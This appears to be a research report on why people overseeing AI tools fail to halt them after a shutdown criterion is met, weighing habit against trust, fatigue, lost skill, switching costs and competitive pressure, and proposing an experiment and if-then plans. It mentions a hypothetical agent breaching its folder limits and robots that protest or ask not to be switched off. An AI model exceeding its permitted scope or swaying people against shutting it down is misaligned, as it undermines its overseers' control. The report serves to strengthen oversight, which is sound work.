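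Pilots who continued an unstable approach tended to agree afterwards that they should have decided otherwise, although most described a normal landing. Their regret is harder to dismiss because a safe landing ought to make the decision look better. About 43% of those who continued said the experience had changed their views on flying unstable approaches, compared with 21% of those who described a go-around.

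Their companies seem to have done little to reinforce the lesson, since pilots who had landed reported little support for the decision and little criticism of it. Smith and colleagues call the result a normalisation of deviance, in which people break a rule so often, with so little consequence, that breaking it becomes the ordinary way to work. The repetition changes what people think is acceptable, though an outsider could easily mistake the result for habit, which also depends on repetition. A crew that has normalised unstable landings might change its behaviour as soon as managers began to ask about each one, whereas a habitual response to a cue would take longer to fade.

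Pilots' recollections suggest that colleagues also made a difference. Someone had prompted the crew to go around in 56% of go-arounds, compared with 13% of continued approaches. Pilots who continued were also more likely to report worrying about losing face or feeling pressure from the rest of the crew to land. A lead who works alone may have nobody to point out a second breach, but also has no colleagues watching who might make them worry about losing face.

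### Workers with permission to stop

In many dangerous industries, any worker may stop a job that looks unsafe. Employers call this stop-work authority, and some ask workers to sign a pledge to use it. The RAD Group, a consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries, according to the trade magazine Safety+Health. Nearly all had a stop-work policy at work, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or step in if they saw something unsafe.

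The poll measured what workers expected to do, not how often they stop work. It is still informative because most said in advance that they wouldn't act, so they weren't describing a plan to act that they abandon at the last moment.

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, concluded from focus groups that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances as well as on their willingness. Workers worry about how others will react, whether anyone will believe them, and whether they will keep their jobs. They may also disagree about how dangerous the work is. Support from managers and teammates helps, as does a clear procedure or official policy that a worker can point to as the reason for stopping.

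*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study at a water company, in which one of the researchers rode along with six repair crews. These crews, by contrast, stopped work often and didn't see it as a big decision. Usually they handed the job to another crew, and they saw this as finding the best way to get it done, not as a safety measure.

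Formal procedures, however, rarely made the repair crews stop. A checklist might lead a crew to consider stopping, but the workers thought that if they couldn't meet a requirement at that site, the next crew probably couldn't either. They believed stopping would delay the repair without making anyone safer.

Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew did not finish, or considered not finishing, at the planned time or with the usual crew. That is much broader than obeying a safety rule, which partly explains why they saw so much stopping. They also studied only ten operators in the repair crews. But the finding suggests a reason for the lead's inaction that is unrelated to practice. The lead has to accept a loss if suspending the agent stops the work, whereas suspending it is just another way to finish the task if a colleague can take over. If the only replacement is an identical agent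 that would make the same edits, the lead may reasonably question the point of suspending the first one.

Havinga and colleagues also point out that training can make workers more willing to challenge a superior during exercises, but the wider programmes that include such training have not been shown to reduce accidents. So an overseer's stated willingness to halt a tool may be a poor guide to whether they will do it.

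### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

Halting a tool is harder for someone who expects to get much less done without it. The best-known evidence about this comes from an experiment designed to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. It was run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR began a larger study that August.

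METR (2026) reported in February on a study of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with AI allowed or forbidden. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

The method became less reliable because developers avoided the condition without AI. Some declined to take part, saying they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task when METR assigned it to the no-AI condition, and one completed none of those tasks.

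METR reported that some developers held back some tasks. It did not report that most developers refused to work without AI, as people sometimes claim. Only one of the 57 developers completed nothing without AI. METR judges that the avoidance affected a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, though it suspects that the most enthusiastic users were among those missing.

METR mainly blames developers' growing expectation that AI would save them time, and thinks that the lower pay probably contributed. One developer described avoiding tasks that might take two hours with AI and 20 without. If he submits such a task, he has an even chance of having to do it without AI, so it takes him 11 hours on average. If he keeps it out of the study, he can use AI and finish in two. Taking part would therefore add nine hours on average, for which METR would pay $450 at the new rate and $1,350 at the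 old one. Someone who values free time at $100 an hour would take part at the old rate but not at the new one.

Developers who left tasks off the list so they could keep using AI on them did so before they knew whether they would have to work without it. They were weighing what they might lose, which takes foresight, so their choice is poor evidence of habit. Opening an AI tool by mistake during a task they had agreed to do without AI would have been better evidence. METR doesn't report whether this happened.

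One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. This sounds more like habit, but people who are used to taking a car also know that it is faster, so the remark could reflect habit, a comparison of effort, or both.

It is unclear whether AI saved these developers that much time. Those who had also been in the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers left out of the study the tasks where they expected AI to help most. It also warns that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable. The expected saving matters to an overseer even if it is wrong, because it is what they think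 they are giving up.

The experiment measured continued use. No AI tool in it had broken a rule, and no one had agreed to stop using one for safety reasons, so we can't infer that these developers would keep using an agent that had met a shutdown criterion. Many of them completed tasks without AI when the study's rules required it, which is mildly encouraging. But METR told them which condition applied to each task, whereas the lead has to notice the breach and then enforce the rule on themselves.

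### Depending on a tool

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 agreed that they were dependent on AI, but existing questionnaires did not classify them as dependent. The researchers think this is because the questionnaires draw on clinical ideas of addiction, while the participants were thinking of frequent use, efficiency and handing work to the chatbot.

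The participants' reasons for using chatbots fit that interpretation. On a five-point scale, the typical dependent user gave the top score to making life easier but only a 2 to managing feelings. Non-dependent users gave these reasons a 4 and a 1. Dependence here looks much like finding a tool very useful, though participants also worried about losing their own abilities. That worry could matter for oversight, since someone who doubts they can do the work alone has more to lose by halting the tool. The study did not ask these users to give up their chatbots, so it can't show whether they would have managed without them.

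Outages and blocks, such as Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023, take a tool away from everybody at once. Unlike METR's participants, users can't avoid this by holding back a task. They can wait, do the work themselves, switch to another AI tool or, in the case of a block, try to get round it. Getting round a block takes several deliberate steps, so it would be evidence of how much people want the tool, while repeatedly opening the blocked page by accident would be better evidence of habit. Either way, somebody else has already decided to stop, which is the part an overseer would find difficult.

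Dependence also features in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), a safety analysis of how people might lose control of AI. The paper uses a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation and its technology as a control system. A controller, here a person, receives information about a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. The analyst asks how each part could fail. For example, the information might be wrong, the person might misunderstand the process, or a command to shut it down might not take effect.

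In one of their scenarios, all of those parts work, and the controllers recognise that they should take an AI system offline, but they aren't willing to. The company may earn its money from the system, or an essential service may rely on it. Powerful investors may object. The people in charge may also have staked their reputations on the project, which makes them slow to admit it has gone wrong.

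Barrett and colleagues present this as a possibility for safety engineers to consider and give no data on how often it happens. Their controllers know what they should do and choose not to do it, so the behavior they describe isn't habit.

In another of their scenarios, which is closer to the pilots' experience, an organisation adopts a safety rule and nothing goes wrong for a while. People conclude that the rule was unnecessary and relax it, although they may only have been lucky. The lead's team could do this openly, by a decision rather than out of habit, if they met after a quiet month and raised the limit from two breaches to five.

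### Switching off a robot

People can also be reluctant to stop a machine for social reasons. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were following their work with interest. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off so that it wouldn't overheat.

Half of the students saw the arm collapse when all of its motors cut out at once, which is how robots normally shut down. Seventeen of those 20 described this negatively, often as dying. The other 20 saw the arm slowly fold itself up before the power went off. Only three of them described it negatively, and most said that the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

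The students had known the robot for two minutes, so they can hardly have formed a habit of leaving it on. The researchers recorded how the students interpreted the shutdown after pressing the switch, but did not test whether anyone hesitated or refused.

Oberlender and Erel summarise some earlier experiments that did look at halting itself. Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated more before turning off a robot that was intelligent and agreeable than one that was less so. Horstmann and colleagues found that people tended to leave a robot on when it protested emotionally. Őrsi and colleagues found that people with a more positive attitude to robots were more likely to comply with a robot's request not to be turned off. These results show that how a machine behaves can affect whether people halt it, even if they have never used it before.

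Oberlender and Erel recommend designing gentler shutdowns so that switching a robot off is less upsetting. This may make people more comfortable, but it might not make them more willing to press the switch. Students who saw the arm fold itself up also rated it as more likeable and more intelligent than those who saw it collapse, and these qualities made people hesitate in Bartneck's experiment. Nobody in the new study had to switch the robot off a second time, so we don't know whether a gentler shutdown would make people more or less willing to do so.

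A coding agent has no arm that slumps when it is shut down, and the lead may feel nothing on closing a terminal window. But many agents write in the first person, thank the user and report on their progress. If an agent responded to Thursday's reprimand by apologizing and promising to be more careful, the lead might find it a little harder to suspend. That reluctance wouldn't depend on habit, because the same reasons would apply on the first day of using the agent.

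## Is habit the cause, or do trust, dependence, fatigue and incentives explain more?

Most of the people who carried on when they should have stopped had reasons. The pilots thought the landing looked safe, and METR's developers expected to lose hours without AI. Overseers of AI tools will have reasons too, and many of these would leave the same record as habit, with a breach and a tool still running. To tell the causes apart, we need situations in which they would lead to different behaviour.

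### What each explanation predicts

If habit is the cause, a person who has sincerely decided to stop will sometimes give the old response anyway, and will do so less often when the cues change, for instance when the "approve" button moves. No rival explanation predicts both. Someone who finds a tool too useful to give up may also break a resolution to stop, but moving the button would give them no reason to keep it.

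| Explanation | Why the tool keeps running | What would separate it from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A familiar cue prompts the practised response before the overseer acts on their decision | The overseer slips despite a sincere intention to stop, and slips less when the cues change |
| Earned trust | The tool has a good record, so the overseer expects its next action to be safe | Checking resumes when the overseer learns that the tool has become less reliable, even on the same screen |
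| Automation complacency | The overseer checks less than the tool's record justifies, and misses the breach | The overseer halts the tool once someone points out the breach |
| Fatigue and workload | The overseer is too tired or busy to check or to act | Halting recovers after a rest, and newcomers do as badly as veterans under the same load |
| Lost skill | The overseer can no longer recognise a bad action or do the work unaided | Retraining helps, but a new screen does not |
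| Switching costs | Stopping would mean lost time or a worse tool | The overseer stops readily when an equally good replacement is at hand |
| Pressure from employers or competitors | Someone rewards carrying on or penalises stopping | Halting rises when the rewards change, and people may relax the rule openly |

Several causes can operate at once. Tired people rely more on habit, so rest might also reduce slips caused by habit. Much of what people call dependence on a tool is lost skill and the difficulty of switching to something else.

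The approval findings fit several of the explanations in the table. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, which habit, complacency and fatigue all predict, and nobody gave them a rest or a new screen to find out which was responsible. Vance and colleagues varied the screen in their app-store experiment, so their result is better evidence that familiar cues matter, although habituation could also produce it.

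In the code-review study, people who reviewed more than one agent's work became more lenient towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). A habit tied to the review page would explain this, but so would growing trust in agents generally. Yu and colleagues also had only 75 reviewer-agent pairs to compare. They think the overall pattern best fits reflexive approval under a growing workload, although approval was hardly related to how long a request had waited.

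Switching costs best fit the behavior of METR's developers, who held tasks back in advance to avoid a loss they foresaw. METR is considering paying developers more so that more of them comply (METR, 2026). Higher pay should work well if switching costs are the cause, but less well if habit is.

### When it pays not to check

People who trust a tool check it less, and sometimes they are right to. Reading a prompt takes time, and most prompts are harmless. Economists speak of rational inattention when people ignore information because attending to it would cost more than it is worth. Reading an approval prompt is worthwhile if:

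p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is dangerous, d is the chance that reading the prompt would catch the danger, L is the loss if the action went ahead, and c is the cost of reading. Suppose that reading catches 80% of dangers, a dangerous action costs $2,000, and reading costs $0.50, or 30 seconds of work at $60 an hour. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a prompt prevents $1.60 in losses on average, so the team lead should read it. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, reading prevents $0.16 in losses, and the lead would do better to approve without looking. Reading breaks even when one action in 3,200 is dangerous.

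Most of the rival explanations change one of these terms. Trust lowers the lead's estimate of p, lost skill lowers d, and fatigue or a deadline raises c. Habit isn't in the formula, which suggests a test. If a company announces that an update has made its agent less reliable, people who skipped prompts for good reason should start reading them that day, while people who clicked through out of habit may keep doing so for a while.

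The software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they adjust their attention roughly as the formula recommends. Almost two-thirds (63.6%) said they check unexpected requests more carefully, 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, and 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, although the prompts presumably looked the same as before. Trust would explain that sort of change, but habit wouldn't. However, these are self-reports, and people may think their attention is more responsive than it is.

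The wording of a prompt affects d, the share of dangers that reading it catches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it analysed, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. Prompts typically show a command rather than what the command will do to the user's files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. If a prompt is so obscure that reading it catches only 20% of dangers, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, reading saves an average of $0.40 per prompt, which is less than it costs. An overseer who skips such prompts may be responding sensibly to a bad prompt.

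Much skimming is therefore reasonable under the formula. A lead who glances at forty requests to read files in a disposable test folder is not being careless, and clicking through them quickly doesn't show that the lead is acting out of habit.

It does not justify assuming that p is low because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the lead has seen 1,000 safe actions in a row. This would happen about 37% of the time if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and about 90% of the time if one in 10,000 were. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 29% chance. On the figures above, reading the next prompt is then worth about $0.58, still slightly more than it costs. The lead can also count those 1,000 actions as safe only if somebody checked them, or if any harm would have become obvious without a check.

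The formula also gives the wrong answer if the lead counts only their own losses. When an agent overwrites another team's settings, that team may bear most of the $2,000. If the lead would bear only $50 of it, reading seems worth $0.04 to them even when one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Skipping the prompt is then rational for the lead, though expensive for the company, and the cause is incentives rather than habit.

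Reading prompts also helps the lead keep an accurate count of breaches, a benefit the formula leaves out. The lead's shutdown criterion depends on that count, so if they miss a breach on Tuesday because they didn't read the prompt, Thursday's breach will look like the first. A prompt may therefore be worth reading even when the single action wouldn't justify it.

Finally, the formula applies to the decision whether to look. Once the lead knows about the second breach, not looking no longer saves anything, and the agreement already specifies what to do. Rational inattention therefore isn't a reason to think the agreement too strict, though the lead may have good ones.

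### Do routine users think less about what AI tells them?

Surveys of frequent users might show whether routine use reduces scrutiny. Two recent surveys point in opposite directions, and neither measured habit strength or the halting of AI tools.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and technology students at five North American universities. Students who trusted generative AI more also used it more routinely (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). Those who used it more routinely reported less reflection in their coursework (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand the material (−0.21). So a student whose routine use was one standard deviation above average scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on reflection, a large difference.

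The researchers estimate the indirect effect of trust on reflection, through use, at −0.39, but report a 95% confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45. An estimate should lie inside its own interval, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that repeatedly handing work to AI trains students to turn to the chatbot as soon as they meet a problem. That would be a habit in the strict sense, but the survey measured how much students used AI, not whether a cue prompted them to. The researchers also suggest that delegating is a rational response to courses that reward efficiency and attach little immediate penalty to shallow work, which is much the same reasoning as in the checking formula. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether using AI makes students reflect less or students who reflect less use more AI. The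 link between use and reflection was no stronger among students with more experience of AI. This counts slightly against an explanation based on repetition, though the researchers only compared two groups, split by self-reported experience.

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) found that frequent users reported more critical thinking about AI. Among 290 American adults who used AI, frequency of use correlated modestly with overall scores on a critical-thinking questionnaire (0.26) and with the part about verifying AI output (0.23), but not reliably with the part about reflecting on AI's wider consequences (0.08). Frequency of use accounts for only about 7% of the differences in overall scores.

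Two of Lau and colleagues' results count against the possibility that people simply described themselves as careful. Scores on the questionnaire were unrelated to a standard measure of the wish to look good. In a separate group of 191 people, those with higher scores were also better at judging whether 12 statements from a chatbot were true. Each additional point on the scale was associated with about 7 percentage points more correct answers, but the scores explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy, so the questionnaire predicts checking behaviour only weakly.

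The two surveys may not conflict, because one asked students how they approach their coursework and the other asked adults how they treat AI output. Someone could check a chatbot's claims carefully and still think less about their own essay. Frequent use might also teach people where the tools fail, or careful people might get more out of AI and so use it more. Lau and colleagues asked about something closer to an overseer's job, and their result counts against assuming that frequent use makes people careless in general. But their participants were consulting a chatbot, not answering a stream of nearly identical prompts, where habit is most likely to have an effect.

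### Do people lose the skill they need to take over?

An overseer may leave a tool running because they can no longer judge its work or do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In some hospitals, AI points out possible growths as the doctor works.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence that doctors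 lose skill after using AI. It also notes that the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after losing it, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the last rate from the first. Three of these seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final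 phase, so their results are weak evidence of any lasting effect.

The Norwegian result weakens the case for lost skill but doesn't settle it. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after losing AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A small decline is possible, but one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted ratio was 0.69, looks unlikely. The two studies counted different types of growth, however. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

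The results might also differ because the Polish centres were still using AI routinely when their doctors performed the later unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI might search less actively because they are used to its help, then start searching properly again once it is gone for good. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would point to complacency or a habit of looking rather than lost skill, and the effect would probably fade faster.

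Both studies measured how well people performed without a tool, not whether they would stop using one. Lost skill also matters more for some shutdown criteria than for others. The lead needs little expertise to see that an agent has edited a file outside its project. But a lead who has written no code for a year may not recognise when the agent has met a criterion such as "stop if the code is insecure".

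### Fatigue, deadlines and rewriting the rule

Surveys often group fatigue with other causes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A break should help someone who skips the review because they are tired, but not someone who skips it because of a deadline. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's work, and shipping it once it passed a test. The deadline explains this well, and the interviewee knew what they were leaving out.

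People who turn off approval prompts may also be making a calculation. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that the software had approved automatically. According to the paper, some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, but its explanation is closer to a high value of c. If fatigue were the main cause, users would turn the prompts back on once they had rested.

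Pressure can also change the rule itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards as the company's AI models reached set levels of capability. The company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. This was a kind of shutdown criterion, though it applied to a whole company's work rather than a single tool. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

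Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe competition as the company's main justification. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

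Habit does not explain this change, because Anthropic revised its intention to pause, in writing and with reasons, rather than failing to act on it out of practice. It says that some models had approached the thresholds without definitely passing them and that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, so it did not ignore a criterion that its models had clearly met. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, note that the company kept its existing safeguards and that a footnote in the old policy would have let it relax them if competitors did not match them. The commitment was therefore weaker than many people believed, and its removal is evidence of how organisations treat inconvenient rules, not of whether people obey the rules they still accept.

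The table offers a way to check whether competition was the cause. Williams and Freund say that under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic does strengthen its safeguards after its rivals strengthen theirs, that will support the view that competitive pressure was the cause. The policy is still changing, and Anthropic lists three further versions by the end of May 2026.

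Williams and Freund also report that, as a side effect, the old rule gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The lead of a small team could easily have the same incentive. If a second breach means losing the agent for the rest of a busy week, the lead may be tempted to classify Thursday's edit as a misunderstanding.

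### An experiment that could separate the causes

For decisions to keep a tool running, the rival explanations have better support than habit does. For quick approvals, habit remains plausible, but so do complacency and fatigue. Nobody has tested these causes against one another in the same people. The following experiment, proposed for this report, would do that.

Participants would use a coding agent or a similar tool every working day for six weeks and answer its approval prompts. At the start, they would agree to a shutdown criterion. If the agent goes outside its assigned folder twice in a week, they must refuse its next request and not open it again until the following week. They would receive fixed pay and have a second tool of equal quality available throughout, which would keep pressure low and make switching easy for everyone.

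After six weeks, the researchers would measure each person's habit strength with a questionnaire about how automatically they open the tool and give approval, and with a score computed from the log, as in the Singapore study. They would also record participants' trust in the agent and their fatigue. The day before the staged breach, participants would say whether they still intend to apply the criterion, and how firmly. The main analysis would include only those who say yes, because failing to apply the criterion is a slip only for someone who still intends to apply it.

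The researchers would then move a randomly chosen half of the participants to a changed interface, with the "approve" button in a different place and a different way of opening the agent. The next day, the agent would go outside its folder for the second time that week. Everyone would see the same on-screen message about it, so that nobody would fail to halt the agent because they hadn't noticed. Another routine request would follow a few minutes later. Participants would count as having halted the agent if they refused that request and didn't open the agent the next morning. Both acts require people to override a practised response, so habit could interfere with either. The researchers would separately measure whether people interrupt a task that is already running, since habit explains failures to act less well.

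A regression would then estimate what each factor contributes:

log-odds of halting = b₀ + b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I) + b₄N + b₅(H × N)

H is habit strength from 0 to 1, I is how much firmer a person's intention is than average, and N is 1 for the changed interface and 0 for the familiar one. If b₁ is negative, people with stronger habits halt less often on the familiar interface even when their intentions are equally firm. If b₃ is negative, a firm intention makes less difference to people with strong habits. Questionnaire studies have mostly failed to find this interaction when habit and intention conflict. If b₅ is positive, the changed interface increases halting most among people with the strongest habits. b₅ matters most because trust, lost skill and pressure give little reason to expect it to be positive.

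Suppose b₀ is 1.4, b₁ is −1, b₄ is 0 and b₅ is 1. A person with average intention and no habit would halt the agent 80% of the time on either interface. A person with the strongest possible habit would halt it 60% of the time on the familiar interface and 80% on the new one. The researchers could add trust and fatigue to the regression to see how much of the difference those explain instead.

To detect halting rates of 80% and 60% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

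n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

About 80 people per group, or 160 in all, would therefore be enough to compare the two interfaces, as long as most participants had formed strong habits by then. The researchers would need to recruit more to allow for people who drop out or no longer intend to apply the criterion.

That comparison alone would not show that habit is the cause, because a new screen may simply make people more alert. To separate the two explanations, half of the participants could get only a few days with the agent before the breach. If novelty is what helps, the new interface should help them about as much as it helps the people with six weeks of practice, but if habit is the problem, it should help the practised group more. Testing for that difference takes a larger sample. If practised people on the familiar interface halt the agent 60% of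 the time and the other three groups do so 80% of the time, each group needs about 140 people, or 560 altogether.

Six weeks of paid work for that many people would be expensive, and some would guess that the breach was a test. A company that already uses agents could do this more cheaply by changing the interface for a random half of its staff and staging a harmless breach. It would first have to measure their habits and ask about their intentions, because otherwise novelty alone could again explain a higher halting rate on the new screen.

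## Can plans, self-monitoring and rehearsal help an overseer stop?

An overseer can prepare for a breach without changing the tool by deciding in advance exactly what to do, watching themselves for the old response, or practising stopping until it comes easily. Psychologists have tested versions of these methods mostly on snacking, smoking and laboratory tasks. None of the tests below involved people overseeing AI tools, so applying their results to overseers is an inference.

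### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties a cue to a response in the form "If X happens, I will do Y." An ordinary intention, such as "I'll halt the agent if it misbehaves", names only the goal, so the person still has to work out at the time whether the agent is misbehaving and how to halt it.

Naming the cue in a plan should keep it in mind, so the person notices it sooner. If the plan also names the response, the cue should prompt that response without a fresh decision. A plan is therefore meant to create in a minute the kind of link between the cue and the response that a habit builds through repetition.

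On average, plans help people do what they intend, but estimates of the benefit have shrunk. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. According to the website The Behavioral Scientist, the effect on behaviour was 0.27 and the average for all outcomes was 0.36. One correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, lowered that average to 0.15.

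If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 means that the average planner does better than about 74% of people without a plan. The figure falls to 61% for an effect of 0.27 and 56% for 0.15, where 50% would mean no effect. A plan takes almost no effort to make, so even a small benefit may be worth having, but a company shouldn't rely on a plan to stop a dangerous tool.

Plans have also worked in workplaces, though for other purposes. In *Field experiment of a very brief worksite intervention to improve nutrition* (2015), health care workers who made plans ate more fruit than those who didn't, and reported monitoring their own behaviour more closely. Trenz and Keith note that organisational psychologists have paid little attention to habits at work.

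### Plans against an existing habit

In *Breaking Habits With Implementation Intentions* (2011), Adriaanse, Gollwitzer and colleagues examined plans to replace a habitual response with a new one. Eating more fruit, by contrast, doesn't necessarily require overcoming a habit. In their third experiment, 75 female students each named a snack they usually ate, the situation that led them to eat it, and a healthier alternative. All resolved to eat less of the usual snack, and one group also planned to eat the alternative whenever the situation arose.

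The researchers then flashed the name of the situation on a screen for a twentieth of a second and timed how quickly each student recognised each snack's name as a real word. A quick answer suggests that the situation had already brought that snack to mind. Students without a plan took 599 milliseconds for the usual snack and 699 for the alternative. Students with a plan took 646 and 624, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

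The plan removed the old response's head start in the race between responses but didn't give one to the new response. Adriaanse and colleagues conclude that people still need a strong intention for the new response to win, at least until they have repeated it often enough to make it a habit. If they are right, a plan is little help to a lead who has come to think the rule is too strict.

Two earlier experiments found the same pattern, but all three results were close to the threshold of statistical significance. The experiments also measured what came to mind soon after people made a plan, not what anyone later ate.

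Behaviour may be harder to change. In *Planning to break unwanted habits*, Webb, Sheeran and Luszczynska (2009) trained people to respond in a particular way, then switched the task. Making a plan reduced how much the old response hurt their performance, but it helped people with stronger habits less. In a second experiment, plans reduced smoking among people with weak or moderate smoking habits but not among those with strong ones.

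Smoking is a poor test of habit alone, because smokers also want the cigarette. But plans worked less well against strong habits in the laboratory too, where the responses presumably brought no pleasure. An overseer who has approved prompts every day for a year may therefore need a plan more than a newcomer does but benefit less from it.

The wording of a plan matters too. Adriaanse and colleagues report that plans in the form "If X, then not Y" have mostly failed to break habits. *Planning what not to eat* (Adriaanse, van Oosten and colleagues, 2011) refers in its title to the "ironic effects" of such plans on unhealthy eating. A lead who plans not to approve forbidden edits still links those edits to approval, while planning to click "deny" links them to a different response.

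### A test of changing course

One experiment comes closer to testing halting, because it measured whether people would abandon a strategy they had chosen. In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) gave 183 people in Hamburg what they described as a general-knowledge test. Participants chose one of three strategies, which differed in how many questions appeared on the screen at once. They then had to justify their choice in writing, which makes people reluctant to change their minds.

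Some participants started at once. Others first told themselves they would work only with the best strategy. Of these, one group also planned to switch strategy if they received disappointing feedback, and another also planned to think about how the strategy had been going.

After 20 screens, all participants were told that they had scored at about the 65th percentile on the first ten, between "poor" and "moderate" on the scale provided. On the last ten, the computer had told half of them that they were doing well and the other half that they were doing badly. All of this feedback was false. The table shows how many then switched.

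| | Recent results were bad | Recent results were good |
|---|---|---|
| No goal or plan | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal and a plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal and a plan to think about it | 70% | 35% |

The plan to switch worked about equally well whether recent results were good or bad, while the plan to think worked only when they were bad. Each percentage comes from just 22 to 24 people, so it is uncertain. The difference that recent results made to the effect of the plan to think also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

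The team lead is in much the same position as the people with good recent results. The agent has broken the rule twice but may have done excellent work since. If the lead plans only to consider suspending it after a second breach, that good work may persuade them to carry on, as a smooth descent persuades pilots to land. In a second experiment, Henderson and colleagues found that time pressure strengthened the effect of a plan to switch but not of a plan to think. A lead with a deadline would therefore probably do better with a plan to suspend the agent than with a plan to consider it.

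The participants had used their strategy for only 20 screens, so this experiment tested reluctance to change course rather than habit. Those who planned to switch had more or less been told to, and some may have switched only because they thought the researchers wanted it. Even so, more than 40% of those who planned to switch kept their strategy. The vague cue may be one reason, since someone could easily decide that the 65th percentile wasn't disappointing.

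### A plan for the team lead

The lead's rule of two outside edits in a week is more precise than "disappointing feedback", but still too vague to act on quickly, because it leaves unclear whether an edit counts if the lead refuses it and what suspending the agent involves. The lead also has to remember on Thursday that there was a breach on Tuesday.

Suppose the team decides that refused edits count. The lead could then make three plans and keep a card beside the screen.

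| If... | then I will... | What this does |
|---|---|---|
| I see a file path outside our folder in a prompt or a list of changes | refuse or undo the edit, and write the date on the card | Makes the cue something visible, and keeps the count on paper |
| I write a second date in the same week | press "stop", remove the agent's access and message the team | Turns the count into a cue, and spells out an unfamiliar task |
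| I go to open the agent while the card shows two dates for this week | open my ordinary code editor | Gives the usual morning cue a different response |

The second plan matters most if the agent is already running, since the lead may never have practised suspending it. The plan gives the lead a first step, and the rest is less urgent once they have pressed "stop". Messaging the team also makes it harder for the lead to restart the agent quietly an hour later.

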